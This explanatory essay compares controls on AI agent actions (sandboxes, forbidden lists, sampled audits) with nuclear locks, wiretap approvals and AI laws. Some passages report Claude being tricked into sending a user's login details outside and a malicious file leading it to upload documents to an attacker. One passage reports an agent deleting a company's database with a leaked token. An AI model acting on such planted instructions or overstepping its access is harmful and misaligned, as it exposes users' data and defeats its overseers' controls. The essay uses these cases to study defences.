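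| Confine the agent | Requests to go beyond the boundary | Everything the agent does inside it |
| Forbid a short list | Which actions go on the list | Harmful actions that nobody thought to list |

Plans seem to get more attention than single commands, since Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) experiment, people could edit an agent's step-by-step plan before the agent began. The agent then turned each main step into one action and filled in the details, so a person who approves the step "refund the customer" has not approved an amount or an account number. People could also take part while the agent carried out each step, and a payment needs that second check even under an approved plan. Plan approval weakens when plans become vague, because almost anything the agent does will then fit them.

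Huang and Zhou, in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), describe a common way to sort actions. Software first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a list of low-risk actions, and sends the rest to a person. Whoever writes the lists considers how easily each action could be undone and how much damage it could do. The MLCommons draft sorts actions into 12 classes. Writing an internal case note is reversible, emailing a customer is hard to reverse, and sending a wire transfer is irreversible. Changing access permissions ranks higher still, because it can expand what the agent can do next.

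Reversibility is a poor guide to actions that only read information. Reading a file changes nothing, but once an outsider has seen a customer's medical record, the disclosure can't be undone. The draft therefore records the sensitivity of an agent's data separately from what the agent can do.

Sorting requests by whether they need approval becomes less careful over time as more kinds of request are moved into the group that doesn't. Wang, Li and Tian, in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026. They found that each click on "always allow" and each session-wide permission widens what an agent may do, and that no product had a principled way to narrow it again. A company could do this itself by removing any permission an agent hasn't used for a month.

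An agent confined to a sandbox asks for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The agent can change files only in chosen folders and contact only approved servers, and it has to ask before going further. The sandbox needs both restrictions because an agent with free network access could send out any secrets it can read, and one with free file access could break out of the sandbox. The 84% figure measures the drop in prompts, not how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented.

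A limit on what an automated system can reach can stop harm that an approver would miss. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to send the employee's login details to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so software that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Blocking the outside address would have stopped the transfer.

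In another case, a malicious file contained instructions for Claude to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox boundary didn't stop the upload because Anthropic's server, which the product needs to work, was on its list of approved addresses. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything an agent can do there. It now blocks requests that use someone else's account key.

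Anthropic acknowledges that confinement takes work to maintain, because each new capability has to be configured. Confinement also kept some customers' security software from monitoring what the agent was doing. The boundary weakens as people give the agent access to folders and servers for particular jobs and then leave that access in place, which approves later uses in advance.

A list of forbidden actions takes none of the approvers' time. In the draft's example, a coding agent may read code, run tests and propose changes, but may not merge them, deploy them, change access controls or read secrets. The bank can enforce some of these limits by not giving the agent the tools for those actions. Forbidding specific commands is weaker, since an agent can often get the same result another way. The list should also stay short. If it blocks ordinary work every day, people will ask for exceptions,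 and each exception makes the next one easier to get.

### Dividing up 400 actions

These arrangements work best together. For example, if an agent proposed 400 actions a day, an approver who needed ten minutes to judge each one carefully could review 30 in five hours. Reading all 400 in that time would leave 45 seconds for each.

The company first sorts the actions. Two are on the forbidden list, 380 are easy to undo and stay inside the sandbox, and 18 are hard to undo. The company then randomly picks 5% of the 380 for the approver to examine afterwards, and adds one planted error.

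| Type of action | Number a day | What happens | Careful judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 2 | Software blocks them | 0 |
| Reversible | 380 | All go ahead, and the approver audits 5% | 19 |
| Hard to undo | 18 | The approver decides 10, and 8 wait | 10 |
| Planted error | 1 extra | Software stops it if the approver doesn't | 1 |

Without a throttle, 40 hard-to-undo actions would be waiting for approval after five days. The company therefore stops the agent from starting work that would add another whenever ten are waiting. Over time, the agent can complete only ten hard-to-undo actions a day. The throttle directly holds back eight of the 400 actions, or 2%, although other work may depend on them. If the 18 hard-to-undo actions belong to a few similar jobs, approving a plan for each job might clear them all, provided the plans state the exact recipients and amounts.

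The audit covers errors among the 380 actions that go ahead. If the software selects each action independently with probability *a*, and the auditor recognises a share *c* of the errors examined, then the chance of catching an error that occurs *k* times at least once is:

1 − (1 − *ac*)^*k*

The table shows the results for a 5% audit. The last column uses the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

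| Times the error occurs | Auditor recognises every error | Auditor recognises 70% | Auditor recognises 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% | 7% |
| 50 | 92% | 83% | 29% |

Even a perfect auditor who checks a random 5% of actions finds a repeated error only at its 20th occurrence on average. That is acceptable for mislabelled invoices if staff can still find and correct the earlier ones, but far too late for payments to a thief. To have a 95% chance of catching a single error, a company would have to audit 95% of all actions, so it makes more sense to review irreversible actions before they happen.

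The audit can also check the sorting if the auditor asks whether each action belonged in its group as well as whether it was correct. If the software wrongly treats four hard-to-undo actions a day as reversible, the audit has a 64% chance of selecting at least one of them in a five-day week and a 98% chance in four weeks.

If the agent's work doubles to 800 actions a day, a 5% audit would take 38 judgements, more than the approver can make in a day. Keeping the audit at 19 actions lowers its share to 2.5%, and the chance that it includes an error that occurs ten times falls from 40% to 22%. The smaller share matters less when the number of errors grows with the work. If 1% of reversible actions are wrong, a random sample of 19 has about a 17% chance of including an error at either volume, but at the higher volume twice as many bad actions will have gone ahead by the time the auditor finds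 one.

The doubled workload also brings 36 hard-to-undo actions a day, and the approver still has time for only ten. The audit is the easiest thing to cut, because nobody is waiting for its results. Without the audit, the approver could decide 29 of the 36, but nobody would check the other 760 actions or whether the software had sorted them correctly.

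## Can laws and physical locks hold an approval at its level?

A company can drop its own audits and limits whenever it gets busy. Some approvals are better protected because a law names the approver or a machine won't work without the approver's code. Nuclear weapons are a good test of both protections because few actions are more consequential than using them, and the US government has declassified many of the related orders.

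### Eisenhower's advance permission

Even authority over nuclear weapons moved down from the president for the sake of speed. In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they couldn't reach him. Burr (2001) published the detailed instructions through the National Security Archive at George Washington University. The commanders included the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and the American commanders for Europe and the Atlantic. They could act in emergencies such as a submarine missile launch against the United States or a major assault by Soviet or Chinese forces on large American forces overseas. Their authority lasted only until they could contact the president or his stand-in.

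Eisenhower placed unusually tight limits on this advance permission. He reviewed the drafts himself and objected that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. According to the National Security Archive, he also insisted that the commanders not delegate the authority, for instance to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without a president's specific approval.

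The rules also depended on the likely harm. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote in a 1964 summary that commanders could act without consulting the president only against military threats at sea or high in the atmosphere, such as incoming bombers. In other cases they first had to make every effort to reach him, unless they would lose their own forces by waiting.

As far as the documents show, these limits kept the authority with the top commanders. But the commanders' orders stayed much the same under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, and became more dangerous as Soviet forces grew. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes an October 1968 meeting where Johnson's advisers discussed these orders. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, the orders still called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union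 and China, even if the attack was accidental or used no nuclear weapons. "This was dangerous," the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told Johnson. The Joint Chiefs agreed, and the next day Johnson approved instructions that allowed a limited response against the country that had attacked.

Johnson tightened these orders without waiting for an accident, but secrecy may have delayed the change. When the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater raised the commanders' authority in the 1964 election, Johnson denied that they had any, so voters had little chance to question it. The public doesn't know whether any of that authority survives. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cites unnamed sources who said in 1998 that some elements were still in place.

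### Who holds the code?

A written order can't physically stop someone who has the weapon. By the early 1960s the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, and Kennedy wondered whether American control of them satisfied U.S. law. He and Bundy halted further deliveries until there were plans for locks, according to the National Security Archive.

In June 1962 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962) ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. Engineers later called these locks permissive action links. Most of the larger weapons would get an electromechanical lock that kept them from working until someone entered a numerical code. Some bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug.

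Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out four things that a lock might do:

- stop a mentally ill individual from using a weapon
- meet the legal requirement of American control
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle
- make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it

He thought the available locks would probably stop a lone individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. Making a seized weapon useless would need more research, because thieves would have time to work around the lock.

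Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If necessary, the American officer guarding the weapon could have it, which would restore the readiness and control that existed before the locks. A lock therefore keeps approval at a senior level only while the code stays there, and a single message can send the code down without visibly changing the lock.

AI agents present the same problem. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed an access token, but somebody had left one in a file the agent could read.

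### Eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had undermined a lock on its own Minuteman missiles. Before 1977, he wrote, it set the unlock code to 00000000 because it worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. The military told Congress that such a code "has never been used" to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

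Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. A 1973 manual shows eight code switches on the launch panel and tells crews to keep them at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist has a crew member turn the enable switch but has no step for entering a different code. The 1978 checklist includes that step.

Even better evidence comes from Strategic Air Command's official history of 1977, which Blair quotes. It describes ending the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code". From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order. So the crews must have had the code beside them before the change, whatever its digits were.

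The computer scientist Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused permissive action links with a different safeguard, the use control system. The distinction affects whether the Air Force disobeyed Kennedy. His 1962 order covered weapons assigned to NATO, and a year later the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for Minuteman until a feasibility study was ready. The Air Force may therefore have broken no order. But with either device, a code already set on the panel doesn't stop anyone in the room.

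The 1977 change began with Strategic Air Command's plan to save money by having fewer crew members. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. According to Blair, crews had already been doing this for years, against the rules. To make up for having only one officer awake, the command took the code out of the launch centre. The pressure to save effort that usually weakens approvals led it to loosen one safeguard and tighten another. It was probably a good exchange, because the new safeguard worked even if both officers were asleep. Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

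### What does a second person add?

The sleeping crews weakened the two-person rule, which applies to anyone working on a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the rule is meant to ensure that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act". Under the instruction, people may break the rule in an emergency that threatens their safety or the weapon's security, but war exercises don't count as emergencies.

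The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require two people to be present, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. One of the two launch officers may sleep, but both must be awake in certain situations, such as when someone has opened the container of codes for checking orders or when most kinds of visitor are present. Both officers must verify a launch order before acting on it. Normally, at least two launch centres must be able to monitor and block each missile. If only one centre sends a launch command, a timer gives the others at least 30 minutes to notice and stop it.

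The two-person rule doesn't specify a rank, although one of the two officers in a launch centre must be the crew's commander. The rule is weaker when both people want the same shortcut, as the sleeping crews apparently did. Someone from outside the group can help. An American survey of European bases, *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), found that allied staff worked so closely with the weapons that they helped enforce the rule on the Americans. The Air Force can't relax its missile safety rules on its own, because it carries them out under the defense secretary's direction.

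### When the wrong signature ruins the case

Courts can protect an approval requirement by refusing evidence gathered under an approval from someone who lacked the authority to give it. A 1968 US law required federal investigators to get approval from the Attorney General, or an Assistant Attorney General he had specially designated, before applying to a judge for permission to tap a phone.

Some of these approvals came from Sol Lindenbaum, the Attorney General's executive assistant. In *United States v. Abramson*, the Attorney General was away, so Lindenbaum approved the request himself. The government admitted that he had read the files and concluded from earlier cases that the Attorney General would approve. In *United States v. Robinson* (1973), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found that Attorney General John Mitchell had played "no part whatsoever" in three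 other approvals. Mitchell had given Lindenbaum general authority to act.

Lindenbaum may have predicted his superior's decisions well, but an aide who relies on past approvals is likely to miss the rare request that the superior would have refused.

Lindenbaum's role came out when the defendants in a drugs case challenged the evidence against them. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not use evidence from a wiretap he had approved. The Court noted that the appeals court had said his approval struck at "the very heart" of the law.

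In a companion case, United States v. Chavez, the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether to exclude evidence from two wiretaps based on who had actually approved them, not who was named in the paperwork. It excluded the evidence from the wiretap that Lindenbaum had approved. It allowed the evidence from the other because the Attorney General had approved that one himself, although the paperwork wrongly named one of his assistants.

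Defence lawyers are powerful enforcers of this rule because they badly want to know who approved a wiretap and can question the government about it. Officials also can't easily repair a mistake. The Florida court doubted that the Attorney General could have satisfied the law by endorsing the wiretaps afterwards.

But the penalty matters only when prosecutors want to use the evidence. If a wiretap produces nothing useful, probably nobody will ask who approved it. The rule also does little to ensure careful reading, since an Attorney General who signed applications without reading them would still satisfy it. And excluding reliable evidence can let a guilty person go free. Few organisations would accept so serious a consequence for breaking an internal rule.

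Congress later gave more officials this authority, adding the Deputy and Associate Attorney General in 1984, according to the U.S. Code. The Code's current *Authorization for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* also lets the Attorney General designate Deputy Assistant Attorneys General in the Criminal Division and, since 2006, in the National Security Division.

In 1986 Congress let any government attorney approve an application to intercept electronic communications, such as emails, in any federal felony investigation. The 1968 law had covered only phone calls and speech, so this wasn't a straightforward loosening. But as people send messages instead of calling, more of their conversations come under the lower requirement without further change in the law. A judge must still approve each interception.

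After the Supreme Court stopped officials from quietly delegating wiretap approval, Congress delegated some of it to a list of officials. This is still better than Lindenbaum's arrangement, because anyone can read the list and ask Congress to shorten it.

### Permissions that expire

An expiry date is supposed to stop a temporary permission from becoming permanent. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 applies this idea to the extra powers a president gains by declaring a national emergency. Each emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the preceding 90 days to continue it.

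Some national emergencies have lasted for decades. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it. President George W. Bush declared another three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and his successors have renewed that one too.

An emergency's long survival doesn't prove that nobody reviews it. If every renewal were a real decision with a one in twenty chance of ending the emergency, about one emergency in ten would still last through 45 renewals. A better test would be to count how many of the emergencies due for renewal each year lapse, and to check whether anyone presented new evidence for continuing the others.

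Still, the Act makes renewal easy. The president only has to publish a notice, and would lose the emergency powers by not renewing. Letting an emergency lapse can also do immediate harm. The Iran emergency supports economic sanctions, so letting it expire without replacing it would weaken them, even if the president didn't intend that.

Congress was supposed to provide an outside check. The original law let the two houses end an emergency without the president's agreement, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling invalidated such votes. Congress now needs a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 it voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override him. It succeeded in 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency.

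Expiry dates should work better for permissions that nobody would miss, such as an AI agent's unused access to a folder. If the agent uses its access every day, staff will probably renew it automatically, so someone who doesn't depend on the agent should decide whether to renew it.

### What do the AI rules require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring and policing, to design them for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't set a rank for these people, but another part of the Act requires organisations to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

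Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can drop this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Those agencies are likely to be major users of such systems, so the exception could cover much of their use.

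How much the second person helps depends on why the first one makes mistakes. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches, and each person can recognise 70% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the first person lets 30 through and the second stops 21 of those, leaving nine. But if 20 of the 30 photographs are too blurred for anyone to judge, the second person can stop only seven of the other ten, leaving 23. The Act's introductory text suggests that automatic logs of the two checks could be enough, but a log of two clicks doesn't show that anyone compared the faces.

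The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rule on biometric matches takes effect on the earlier date. Once the duties apply, companies that break them will risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

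The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets the rank required to approve a type of autonomous weapon, but not each attack, so one approval can cover thousands of attacks. An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets by itself. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most types before the military develops them, and a similar group must approve them again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

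Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, generally don't need this senior review. But an operator may select a "specific target group", and Just Security points out that the directive doesn't specify how narrow the group must be. Suppose an operator selects a formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive 20 minutes later. If the drones may search the area for each tank, the software makes part of the selection. A broad definition of a group would let more weapons avoid the senior review, which would be another form of reclassification.

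Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that, for individual attacks, the directive requires weapons that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". It leaves "appropriate" open, which American diplomats said in 2016 was deliberate because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. That is reasonable, since a crew under missile attack has seconds to decide and the planners of a strike may have months. But it is hard to show that a commander has broken such a vague standard.

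The phrase "human in the loop" is an even weaker requirement. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, objects that it sets no minimum for the quality of the human's involvement. He compares it to a car with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts its speed to the traffic. The driver is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only supervises it if the loop is only speed control. An official can therefore often put a human in the loop by describing the process differently.

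In a 2026 memorandum on speeding up military use of AI, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The review was still under way when Just Security recommended clearer definitions. Those definitions are more important under the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, in which AI could start some steps itself.

Congress may also extend the directive to targeting software. A provision in the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would require guidelines for AI that helps plan operations, develop targets, choose weapons or recommend attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said that people with different expertise check one another in ordinary planning, whereas it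 is almost impossible to see how AI reached a decision.

Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress but expects it will be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. His concern applies to any approval rule written into law, because whatever makes the rule hard to weaken also makes it hard to correct. The guidelines also may not specify an approver's rank, since the quoted text of the provision doesn't name one.

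### When is waiting cheaper than bypassing the rule?

These rules protect different parts of an approval.

| Rule | Does it fix the approver's rank? | Does it require a real decision? | What happens if someone bypasses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded lock | Only while the code stays at that rank | No | The weapon doesn't work |
| Two-person rule | No | Partly, because both people must be able to spot a wrong step | The Air Force has to report the violation |
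| Wiretap approval | Yes | The right official must decide, but may do so quickly | The court can exclude the evidence |
| Emergency renewal | Yes, the president | No | The emergency ends |
| Article 14 | No | Yes, with two separate checks for some biometric matches | Regulators can impose fines once the duties apply |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for most new types of autonomous weapon | "Appropriate" judgment, which it doesn't define | The Pentagon decides |
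| "Human in the loop" | No | No | Nothing, unless another rule applies |

For a rule that people can break, a simple comparison shows when they have a reason to obey it. Bypassing the approver pays if:

cost of waiting > chance of getting caught × penalty

Suppose each hour of waiting for the chemical plant's director costs $600, the penalty for switching off an alarm without approval is $100,000, and the plant catches 2% of offenders. The expected penalty is then $2,000. When the director receives three requests an hour, an answer takes 20 minutes and waiting costs $200, so obeying is cheaper. At 5.9 requests an hour, an answer takes ten hours and waiting costs $6,000, so bypassing the director is cheaper, even though the rule and the penalty haven't changed.

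An approval rule is therefore most likely to last if the penalty for breaking it is severe, if an outsider has a reason to look for violations, and if few requests need approval. The wiretap rule met the first two conditions, because violations were punished severely and defence lawyers were determined to find them. An outsider matters because an organisation that benefits from a shortcut has little reason to catch the people taking it. Having few requests keeps the wait short. It also gives the approver time to read each one, which none of these penalties can guarantee.

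A lock works differently because the action fails without the code, even if nobody is watching. A company whose AI agent prepares payments could have its bank refuse any transfer over $100,000 unless the finance director confirms it on a device the agent can't reach. The director could check three such transfers a day, but if there were 300, she would probably hand the device to an assistant, and the bank would receive the same confirmations as before.
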